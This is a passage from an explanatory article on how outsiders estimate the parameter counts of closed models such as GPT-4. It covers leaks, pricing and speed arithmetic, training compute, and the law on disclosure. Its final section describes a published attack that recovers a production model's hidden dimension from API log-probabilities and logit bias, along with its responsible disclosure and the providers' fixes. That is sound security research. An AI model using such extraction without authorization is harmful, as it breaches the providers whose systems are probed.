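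His description of the design was also imprecise. He said that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times, but developers normally train the experts in a mixture-of-experts model together.

#### 1.8 trillion

Patel and Wong published the most detailed account on 10 July 2023, for paying subscribers. Its contents leaked onto Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin within a day, and most people know them only from summaries. Their account is the source of the claims that GPT-4 has 16 experts, about 280 billion active parameters and 120 layers. The Decoder adds that the part of GPT-4 that handles images has parameters beyond the 1.8 trillion.

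The leaked numbers are consistent with one another. HackerNoon repeats the claim that OpenAI trained the model on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second at the usual precision, so the cluster could have done between 6.1 and 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. The leaked active parameters and training tokens imply 2.2 × 10²⁵, so OpenAI would have used 32% to 36% of the chips' maximum speed. That is believable for so large a run, given that Narayanan and colleagues reached 52% on 3,072 of the same chips. The leaked training cost of $63 million is also believable, at a little over a dollar per chip per hour. Someone inventing the figures would have had to do these calculations first, but a well-informed outsider could have done them, so the consistency is not proof.

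People who copied the leak added mistakes of their own. Wall Street News (2023) gave the total as 18 trillion parameters and each expert as 1.11 trillion, ten times the leaked figures, but kept the leak's 280 billion for the active parameters. It also gave 560 trillion operations per token, although two operations for each active parameter would make 560 billion. Another version, from a tweet that its writer later deleted, has 15 experts of 120 billion parameters each. Pages such as Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4* repeat the 16-expert breakdown without adding evidence for it.

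#### Nvidia's "GPT-MoE-1.8T"

In March 2024 Huang said at Nvidia's annual conference that "the state-of-the-art OpenAI model" had about 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the transcript in *Think in Context*. He didn't name GPT-4. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2024) reported the remark as being about GPT-4, which is the natural reading, although OpenAI's newest model by then was GPT-4 Turbo.

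Nvidia's engineers used the same number, 1.8 trillion parameters, when they presented the company's next chips. Nvidia's *Demystifying AI Inference Deployments for Trillion Parameter Large Language Models* examines how best to run a "GPT 1.8T MoE" with 16 experts on 64 chips. Another Nvidia post, about its GB200 servers, calls the model "GPT-MoE-1.8T". Neither post links the model to OpenAI.

Huang's arithmetic doesn't look like inside knowledge, although Nvidia is the best-placed outsider because OpenAI trained and ran its models on Nvidia's chips. In a rough illustration for a keynote, he multiplied 1.8 trillion parameters by "several trillion" tokens and got 3 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. By the usual rule for training compute, that result fits a dense model trained on 3 to 5 trillion tokens, not a mixture of experts trained on 13 trillion. Later in the talk he said that training such a model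 had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips of the A100's generation. That matches the SemiAnalysis leak, and his "apparently" suggests that he didn't know it first-hand.

### Are the sources independent?

Five people or organizations have given figures, but the 1.8 trillion figure may come from only one or two sources. The totals from Hotz and SemiAnalysis differ by only 4%, and similarities between their designs suggest that the two accounts may not be independent. SemiAnalysis's sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters have the same total as eight of 222 billion, which is close to Hotz's design, and the two experts active at a time also total 222 billion. Hotz mentioned the number 16 too, but as the number of times the model runs for each answer. His version reads like a garbled account of the design that SemiAnalysis published three weeks later.

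Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming framework PyTorch, replied to Hotz that he "might have heard the same" and that such information was "passed around" without anyone saying it aloud. The Decoder took this as a sign that the rumour was credible. The reply is some evidence that Hotz didn't make the figure up, but it adds little evidence that the figure is correct if everyone was repeating the same leak.

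SemiAnalysis probably did not get its information from Hotz. Patel and Wong say that the firm had already outlined GPT-4's architecture in January 2023, five months before the podcast. Their account is also far more detailed than his. Nvidia's figure came eight months after theirs and has the same parameter total and number of experts, so Nvidia's engineers could have copied it from the press. They needed a realistic large model for a demonstration, and the SemiAnalysis design was the most detailed one in circulation. They may instead have known the real design from working with OpenAI and felt free to use it once it had leaked. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

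The 1.8 trillion figure is still probably close to the truth. SemiAnalysis has a record of detailed reporting on AI hardware, its numbers pass the arithmetic checks, and the head of Nvidia, OpenAI's main chip supplier, repeated the total on stage. An error of 10% or 20% would not be surprising, and would barely affect the claim that models grew by four orders of magnitude. The estimate of 280 billion active parameters has weaker support, because neither Hotz nor Nvidia gave an active count.

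Confirmation would have to come from someone with direct access to the model. OpenAI could publish the parameter count or release the weights. Nearly as good would be a court filing, a document submitted to a regulator, or a statement of the figure by a named former employee who had worked on the model. None of these seems to have appeared by December 2026. OpenAI's silence about the 1.8 trillion figure does not confirm it, even though Altman quickly denied the 100 trillion figure, because the company has a policy of not discussing model sizes.

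In December 2024, Erdil stated as fact in Epoch AI's newsletter, without a source, that GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. A month later, Epoch AI's database still had no parameter count for GPT-4, so a chart of the trend plotted from that version omits the model that most people think of as its end point.

### Sizes in Microsoft papers

Two papers from Microsoft researchers have looked like accidental disclosures, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest partner and runs its models on its own servers.

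The first was *CodeFusion*, an October 2023 paper on a program-writing model with 75 million parameters. It compared the model with much larger ones and listed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. Readers noticed at once because most people had assumed that GPT-3.5 Turbo was as large as GPT-3. The researchers then withdrew the paper, calling the number "inappropriately sourced conjecture" and saying that they had no direct knowledge of it. They had taken it from a February 2023 Forbes article, which gave no evidence for the figure and appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo.

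The Forbes article exists and gives 20 billion parameters for ChatGPT, so the notice's explanation is credible, though some people suspected that it was a cover story for a real leak. The number could still be correct, but the paper is no better evidence for it than the article.

The second paper, released in December 2024 by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington, introduced MEDEC, a test of how well models find errors in clinical notes. It gave approximate parameter counts for several of the closed models tested: 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, 200 billion for GPT-4o, 8 billion for GPT-4o mini and 175 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. News sites reported these figures as a leak, although the researchers had written that most were estimates.

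The paper's figures appear to come from public sources. For GPT-4 the researchers used Hotz's total of 1.76 trillion, not the 1.83 trillion that the SemiAnalysis breakdown adds up to. Their 200 billion for GPT-4o matches an estimate Erdil had published about two weeks earlier, which he said could easily be off by a factor of two. Their figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less than half of Erdil's guess of 400 billion, and Microsoft would have had no special knowledge of an Anthropic model. The researchers don't seem to have withdrawn the paper, and people still cite the GPT-4o figure as "Microsoft's", but it should count as another estimate, possibly copied from Erdil's.

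### Why companies keep sizes secret

OpenAI gave two reasons for not disclosing GPT-4's size: competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more capable.

Companies have a competitive reason to keep parameter counts secret. Rivals can use a count to estimate roughly how much a company spends on each token it serves, especially if they also know the active count, and to get some idea of the training budget. Patel and Wong thought that OpenAI was protecting a design that others could replicate, and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to match GPT-4 soon. Hotz was more scathing, saying that companies are secretive when they are "hiding something that's not that cool" and that anyone could get the same result by spending eight times the money. Both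 explanations imply that the design was easy to copy, which would make secrecy valuable, at least for a while.

Companies also have a reason to avoid discussing model size. After the rumour that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters, many people expected it to be hundreds of times better than GPT-3, and any true figure would have disappointed them. In April 2023, Altman said that the era of "giant models" was ending and that developers should aim for capability rather than parameter count (Fortune, 2023). Parameter counts do predict ability poorly across different designs, but that is a reason to publish the number with an explanation. Altman's argument also suits a company that would prefer not to publish it.

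The safety reason for secrecy is much weaker for size than for other details. Someone who learned that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters would still need the chips, data and engineers to build it. OpenAI's stronger argument is that details reveal more in combination, and that a company that publishes one will face pressure to publish the rest. As a compromise, OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

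Critics of the secrecy mostly make a scientific argument. Without knowing a model's size, nobody outside the company can tell whether a better score came from a larger model, more text or a better method. Outsiders also can't reliably estimate how much energy the model uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023, therefore included model size among the hundred disclosures on which it scored developers. Secrecy can also lead researchers to rely on rumours. *CodeFusion* compared its model with others to show how small it was, and used a rumoured size for ChatGPT because there was no official figure.

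OpenAI publishes sizes when it releases a model's weights, as it did for two open-weight models in August 2025. The competitive reason for withholding GPT-4's size has largely expired, because OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025 and Chinese companies now publish mixture-of-experts models with more total parameters. OpenAI may still be withholding the figure because releasing it would prompt questions about its current models.

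### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires developers of closed models to record the models' sizes. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, a developer must keep technical documentation that includes "the architecture and number of parameters" and give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The Act bars officials from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential information.

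The Act also gives companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products a right to information about the model, including its architecture and number of parameters. However, this right is subject to the protection of trade secrets, so a developer that regards its parameter count as a trade secret has grounds to resist disclosing it.

The public has no right to see either set of documents. Developers must publish a summary of their training content, but it doesn't have to include the model's size. The Act exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties if the developer publishes the weights and architecture, which already reveal the size. The sizes of closed models remain known to the developer and, on request, to officials.

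The Act also treats training compute as more important than size. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the leaked design would put GPT-4 at about twice that. The European Commission can also consider several other criteria, including the number of parameters, when it decides whether a model belongs in this class. The Commission must publish a list of these models, so the public may learn that a model is on the list without learning its size.

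These duties may never apply to GPT-4 in practice. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, and OpenAI could retire GPT-4 completely by then. American law requires less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety frameworks and a report on each new model, but neither has to include a parameter count.

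## Estimating a closed model's size from its speed and price

OpenAI can keep GPT-4's parameter count secret, but anyone who pays to use a closed model can measure its speed and see its price. Both depend on size, because a larger model takes longer to generate each token and occupies more hardware while it does so. They also depend on the chips, the software and the profit margin, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

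### How size limits speed

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to move parameters from their memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, and their memory bandwidth (the amount of data they can read per second) sets a minimum time:

time per token ≥ bytes read / total memory bandwidth

Nvidia's H200 chip reads about 4.8 terabytes a second, so 16 of them read about 76.8 terabytes a second. If they ran a model of GPT-4's reported size, with each parameter stored in one byte (8 bits), reading all 1.8 trillion parameters for each token would take about 23 milliseconds and limit the model to about 43 tokens a second. Reading only the 280 billion active parameters would take less than 4 milliseconds and allow about 270 tokens a second.

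Which of these limits applies depends on how many people the chips serve at once. Companies process requests in batches, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. With a single user, a mixture-of-experts model reads only the experts that the router picked for that user's token. With many users, almost every expert is needed by somebody. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the expected share, assuming that the router picks experts evenly and independently:

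share of experts read = 1 − (1 − active experts / all experts)^users

The leaked GPT-4 design uses 2 of its 16 experts per token. One user therefore needs an eighth of them, 8 users need about two thirds, and 32 users need 99%. Here is what that means on the 16 H200s, at a cost of $3 per chip per hour:

| Users at once | Parameters read | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, all users | Chip cost per million tokens |
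|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 277 billion | 277 | 277 | $48 |
| 8 | 1.22 trillion | 63 | 503 | $26 |
| 32 | 1.81 trillion | 43 | 1,361 | $10 |
| 256 | 1.83 trillion | 42 | 10,700 | $1.24 |

Serving 256 users at once instead of one slows each user's output less than sevenfold and makes each token almost 40 times cheaper. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to fill their batches, and the speed that customers see is a better indicator of a model's total parameters than of its active ones.

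Larger batches stop saving money when the arithmetic takes longer than reading the parameters from memory. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026), Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX and used to work on Google's AI chips, estimates that this happens at a batch size of about 300 users times the ratio of total to active parameters. For the leaked GPT-4 design, that is about 2,000 users. In batches larger than that, the active parameters determine the cost.

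The speeds in the table are upper limits, since they leave out the time chips spend exchanging data. Adding chips increases the bandwidth but also this delay, because the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer. In a simple version of Erdil's model, GPT-4 reaches its top speed of 56 tokens a second on 173 Nvidia H100 chips, and more chips would slow it down.

Erdil found that a dense model's top speed falls roughly with the square root of its size. Google's fastest times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, which fits the rule well. Under this rule, a model that runs half as fast would be four times as large, so misjudging the speed by a factor of two makes the size estimate wrong by a factor of four.

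### From cost to price

The price gives a second way to estimate a model's size if the company's gross margin is known. Gross margin here means the share of the price left after paying for the chips.

price per token = chip cost per hour / (tokens per hour × (1 − margin))

With 256 users, the 16 H200s cost $48 an hour and produce about 39 million tokens in that time, or $1.24 per million tokens. At a margin of 75%, the company would charge about $5 per million.

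Outsiders can see the price of a model but not what it costs to run. If a company charges $10 per million tokens, a 50% margin implies a cost of $5 and an 85% margin implies $1.50. With the same chips and batch, cost is roughly proportional to size, so changing the assumed margin from 50% to 85% reduces the estimated size by a factor of 3.3.

### Erdil's estimates of December 2024

Erdil used both speed and price to estimate model sizes in the newsletter where he argued that leading models had shrunk. He took an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs, assumed H200 chips at $3 an hour, and calculated how fast and how cheaply a company could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. He then compared the results with the speeds and prices OpenAI and Anthropic were offering.

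| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Erdil's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (from the leak) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most 55 | $30 | none |
| GPT-4o | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

GPT-4o had to be much smaller than GPT-4 for OpenAI to serve it comfortably at more than 100 tokens a second. Erdil estimated that it was an eighth of the size but warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion parameters.

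The argument about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was looser. Erdil thought a highly optimized system might barely break even running the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price. Since Anthropic presumably charged well above cost, Sonnet had to be smaller than GPT-4. It also kept most of its speed on prompts of 100,000 tokens. He called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess.

A margin of error of a factor of two now looks too narrow for GPT-4o. Erdil scaled down GPT-4's leaked design, which in effect assumes that GPT-4o uses a similar share of its parameters on each token. DeepSeek V3, which came out two weeks after the newsletter, uses a much smaller share. In his 2025 paper, Erdil calculates that a company could serve DeepSeek V3 at 116 tokens a second for $1.10 per million tokens, on H100s at $2 an hour. The model has 671 billion parameters, more than three times his estimate for GPT-4o,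 yet it could match GPT-4o's speed at a ninth of GPT-4o's price. GPT-4o may still have had 200 billion parameters, but its speed and price don't rule out a total several times higher.

### What outsiders cannot see

#### Number format and speculative decoding

Companies often store parameters in fewer bits than they used in training. Halving the bits halves the bytes the chips must read. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil's model gives 83 tokens a second at $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit parameters, and 122 tokens a second at $0.23 with 4-bit ones. The cost falls by two thirds although the parameter count stays the same.

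Speculative decoding produces several tokens for each reading of the large model's parameters. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on the probabilities both models assigned to it, and replaces the first one it rejects. The procedure is designed to give the text the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written every token. Erdil found that drafts from smaller Llama models were accepted 70% to 90% of the time.

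In his model, with an 80% acceptance rate, Llama 3.1 405B runs at 71 tokens a second instead of 35 and costs about 12% more per token. Someone who knew the speed but didn't know about the speculative decoding would conclude from the square-root rule that Llama had about 100 billion parameters.

#### Batch size

Customers can sometimes buy the same model at two speeds, so speed isn't a reliable guide to size. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 writes 52.8 tokens a second, and about 2.5 times as many in a fast mode that costs twice as much. The square-root rule would wrongly imply that the fast version has about a sixth as many parameters. The premium isn't a reliable guide to the provider's cost either, because in April 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast quoted six times the normal price for a similar gain in speed.

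If Pope's account of the normal speed is right, that speed is a poor guide to a model's size. He expects a company to fill its chips' memory with parameters and users' conversations, and to read all of it once per token. The time per token is then the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth, a ratio that has stayed near 20 milliseconds over many generations of chips. Opus 5's standard speed works out at 19 milliseconds per token. If Anthropic follows Pope's rule of thumb, that speed mostly reflects the design of the chips and would be much the same for a model half the size.

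#### Chips

The same model can run at very different speeds on different hardware. mtrajan's *Inference Blindness* reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes about 230 tokens a second on an H200 and 17,000 on a chip with that one model built into it. This matters for closed models too. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* reports that OpenAI has offered a coding model at 1,000 tokens a second on Cerebras chips.

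The cost of running a model also depends on the hardware. NVIDIA's *What does the inference cost curve look like across model sizes* (2026) claims that its Blackwell chips cut the cost per token of OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model to a fifteenth of the cost on the previous generation. A vendor will pick a flattering comparison, but even a fraction of that improvement could make a new model look much smaller than an old one of the same size.

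Researchers can avoid this problem by running the models themselves. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes a test of estimates based partly on timing, for 32 open-weight models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The researchers set up the servers, so they knew what hardware they were timing, an advantage nobody outside Anthropic has with Claude.

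#### Long conversations and busy servers

A model also has to read its stored data on every earlier token in the conversation, and users can't share this data. In Erdil's example, Mistral Large 2's parameters take up 244 gigabytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes of reading per new token. With more than about seven such users, the model reads more conversation data than parameter data. DeepSeek V3 stores a sixth as much data per token as Mistral Large 2, although it has five times as many parameters.

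Measurements of closed models show how much these designs differ. Epoch AI timed how long several models took to begin answering prompts of up to 900,000 tokens. The wait grew faster than prompt length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models and in proportion to it for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Opus 5's timings were about five times as noisy as Sonnet 5's, and Epoch AI suspects that much of the noise came from queues and from how Anthropic routes requests among its servers.

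#### Margins and subsidies

Pope argues that companies have to price close to cost because competitors would otherwise undercut them. Open-weight models allow a test of this, because their sizes are public and several companies sell access to them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that neither total nor active parameters explained the prices of large models. For many models, prices clustered around the developer's official price, which suggests that sellers copy that price instead of basing theirs on their costs.

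Even a single seller's prices don't rise steadily with size. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) lists what the hosting company Fireworks charged in June 2025:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | $8.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | $3.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | $0.88 |
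| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | $0.90 |

The price per billion total parameters varies by a factor of 3.4 across these four models, and the price per billion active parameters by a factor of 29. Estimating one model's size from another's price per parameter could therefore be wrong by as much as these factors, even when both prices come from the same seller in the same month. Price tracks total parameters much more closely than active ones here, as expected when batches are large, but four models are too few to rely on.

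The companies behind leading closed models seem to follow each other's prices. Willison (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and that their predecessors both cost $10 and $50. Two companies with different chips and different models are unlikely to have had the same costs twice. A company may also sell below cost to win customers, which would make a size estimate based on its price too low.

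### Estimates for models of 2025 and 2026

Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o may also apply to OpenAI's flagship models of 2025. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series through further training of the same base model, GPT-4o.

Such a chain of reasoning might go badly wrong for GPT-5.5. SemiAnalysis describes the model as a return to larger-scale pre-training, and OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for it, twice the price of GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 was still about the size of GPT-4o and price rose in line with size, GPT-5.5 would have about 400 billion parameters. On his website LifeArchitect.ai, Alan D. Thompson quotes an estimate of 9.7 trillion, based on how many facts the model has memorized. The 90% range for that estimate starts at 3.2 trillion, so at least one of the two methods must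 be far off.

Thompson's own estimates combine several kinds of evidence. The *Special edition* (2026) of his newsletter, The Memo, estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has about 5 trillion parameters, based on the model's price, the sizes and prices of comparable mixture-of-experts models, the supply of Google's TPU chips and the number of users. *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) repeats this figure as an outside estimate. Using more evidence helps only if it is independent, and comparable models are weak evidence here because the largest open one at the time had far fewer than 5 trillion parameters.

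The bandwidth formula can at least set a ceiling for Opus 5. Its fast mode writes about 132 tokens a second, which leaves 7.6 milliseconds for each reading. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives a bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 7.5 times that of the 16 H200s. If the chips read every parameter for each token, the largest model that could run at that speed is:

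| Hardware | 8-bit parameters | 4-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H200 chips | 0.6 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| One GB300 rack | 4.4 trillion | 8.7 trillion |

The highest ceiling is 15 times the lowest. Accounting for speculative decoding would raise all the ceilings, while accounting for network delays would lower them. Anthropic also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips, so possibly neither row applies. With the rack and 4-bit parameters, the calculation rules out little more than a model with tens of trillions of parameters.

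### From training compute to size

A different route starts with the training run. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how its researchers fill gaps in their database, gives the first step:

training compute = chips × time × maximum speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates pictures, the company reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilization, that makes 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The usual rule for training compute, turned round, then gives the size of a language model:

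active parameters ≈ training compute / (6 × training tokens)

GPT-4's leaked chip count, training time and token count imply 235 to 430 billion active parameters if the chips ran at 30% to 50% utilization. The leaked figure of 280 billion active parameters falls within that range.

When nobody knows the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. A developer with unusually efficient methods will seem to have used more compute than it did, so Epoch AI restricts the comparison to models of similar efficiency where it can.

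The number of training tokens is often harder to estimate than the compute. Pope tries to derive it from how much people use a model. He assumes that a company keeps its total cost low by spending about equally on initial training, on reinforcement learning (further training in which the model learns from its own attempts) and on serving users. The number of active parameters is a factor in all three costs, so it cancels out, which implies that a model should train on about as many tokens as it will later write. Pope guesses that a model writes 50 million tokens a second for two months, a total he rounds to 200 trillion. His host had heard a figure of 150 trillion.

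Pope then guesses that a leading model has about 100 billion active parameters, though he warns of big error bars. Training it on 150 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who knew only the compute and assumed Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would estimate about 870 billion active parameters, almost nine times as many.

Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if its 90% range extends a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" if it extends a factor of 10 and "Speculative" if it extends a factor of 31. It gives GPT-4's training compute as an example of a speculative estimate, because the information about the chips and training time is second-hand.

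These errors multiply in an estimate of total parameters. The calculation below allows for a factor of 3 error in the number of training tokens, which is generous given Pope's example. The last step, converting active parameters to total parameters, depends on the share that is active. That share is 15% in the leaked GPT-4 design and 3.2% in Kimi K2, so a guess at their geometric mean, about 7%, could be off by a factor of 2.2.

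| Source of error | Compute graded "Confident" | Compute graded "Speculative" |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 | 31 |
| Training tokens | 3 | 3 |
| Share of parameters active | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Combined, if the errors are independent | 6 | 40 |
| Combined, if all point the same way | 20 | 200 |

The combined figure is smaller than the product because independent errors partly cancel. Even so, a factor of 40 either way around 1.8 trillion gives a range of 45 billion to 72 trillion parameters. If the only evidence about GPT-4 were a second-hand account of its training run, we could not tell whether it was larger or smaller than GPT-3.

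## Estimating size from the probabilities a model's interface returns

Speed and price give only a rough idea of a closed model's size, but researchers can calculate its hidden dimension d, or width, exactly from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. Some companies return these probabilities to customers through the model's programming interface (API). Two research teams published methods for this calculation in March 2024. Estimating the parameter count from the hidden dimension still requires guesses about the rest of the architecture.

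### Why the probabilities reveal the hidden dimension

To predict the next token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary to give every token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while d is usually a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently.

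Take a toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Its matrix has the rows (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "dog", (1, 1) for "fish" and (2, −1) for "bird", so the score for "bird" is twice the first hidden number minus the second. Three prompts might give these scores:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
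| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can still notice that list C is twice list A minus list B. Any other prompt would also give a combination of A and B, because the hidden vector contains only two numbers. The outsider can therefore infer from the two independent lists that the hidden dimension is 2. With a real model, the outsider collects lists until every new one is a combination of earlier ones, then counts the independent lists to find the hidden dimension.

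Real interfaces return logarithms of probabilities instead of scores. For any one prompt, these differ from the scores by the same constant for every token, which is easy to remove. Computers also round numbers, so no list is an exact combination of others. Researchers therefore measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. The variation drops sharply after the first d directions, because only rounding errors remain.

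Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Five of the results were within 1 of the true hidden dimension, including 8,192 for a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. The sixth, for the smallest GPT-2, was 757 instead of 768 because that model uses only 757 directions.

### The OpenAI measurements

No major company's interface returned a full list of scores. OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, for instance to block unwanted words. By combining these features, a customer could piece together the full list over many requests. Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to try this on five models.

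| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct, which makes them far better supported than any other outside estimate of a closed model's architecture. The researchers published the first three because OpenAI was retiring those models, and withheld the other two at OpenAI's request. The published figures add little to the history of model growth, because ada and babbage are probably two models that the GPT-3 paper had already described. One has a hidden dimension of 1,024 and 350 million parameters, and the other has a hidden dimension of 2,048 and 1.3 billion parameters.

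The second team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), published a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists from a slightly later version of the model and found the drop that indicates the hidden dimension between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and because any corrupted lists would make the result too high. That would require about 500 of the lists to be corrupted. A hidden dimension of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement without any corruption, and GPT-3's own 12,288 isn't a power of two either. The measured range is best read as an upper limit on the hidden dimension.

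### From hidden dimension to parameter count

The usual formula for a dense transformer's parameter count is 12 × layers × the hidden dimension squared, which gives 6.4 billion parameters for a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 32 layers. The number of layers is a guess because the measurement covers only the model's last matrix, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers.

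Finlayson and colleagues argued that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably has about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size and unusually wide or narrow models often perform worse. The second reason is weaker, as Kaplan and colleagues had found that a model with 6 layers did almost as well as one of equal size with 48.

Even so, GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost certainly not a dense model of GPT-3's size. A dense model with a width of 4,650, the upper limit, would need about 670 layers to reach GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and GPT-3 has 96. It would need about 77 layers to reach the 20 billion parameters that Forbes reported, which is deep for that width but possible.

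Mixture-of-experts models cause much larger errors, because adding experts increases the parameter count without changing the hidden dimension. All the models below, from the list in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, have a hidden dimension of 2,048:

| Model | Layers | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B (dense) | 16 | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
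| OLMo 2 1B (dense) | 16 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Qwen2.5 3B (dense) | 36 | 3.1 billion | 3.1 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 16 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture of experts) | 48 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

The largest has 25 times as many parameters as the smallest. Knowing the number of layers wouldn't be enough to determine the total, since OLMoE has the same width and depth as OLMo 2 1B but nearly five times as many parameters. The number of active parameters varies much less, by a factor of about three.

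This method would probably have underestimated GPT-4's size. The leaked figures give it 120 layers and experts of 111 billion parameters each. At 8d² parameters per layer in each expert, that implies a hidden dimension, d, of about 10,750. The 55 billion shared parameters imply about 10,700 if they are the attention parameters (4d² per layer). This close agreement is another sign that the leaked figures are consistent with each other. If they are right, GPT-4 has a smaller hidden dimension than GPT-3, and the dense formula would give it only 166 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-3 has and an eleventh of the reported total.

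Measuring GPT-4's hidden dimension could have tested the leak. GPT-4's interface had the same weakness as the others, but Carlini and colleagues had permission to measure only the five older or smaller models, and nobody seems to have published a figure for GPT-4 before OpenAI restricted access.

### How companies restricted their interfaces

The team warned the affected companies in December 2023, according to its blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that adjust scores and ask for probabilities at the same time, which makes the measurement much more expensive but not impossible. The method didn't work on Claude because Anthropic had never let customers adjust scores.

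A company could also disguise the hidden dimension. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 by adding extra columns to its last matrix and feeding them random noise. An outsider can't be sure a measured value is genuine unless the company confirms it.

Access has since widened at Google, which announced in July 2025 that it was officially adding token probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned probabilities for 5 to 20 tokens. These included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and every xAI model on offer. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, therefore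 went too far when they wrote, a few months after Google's announcement, that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to token probabilities.

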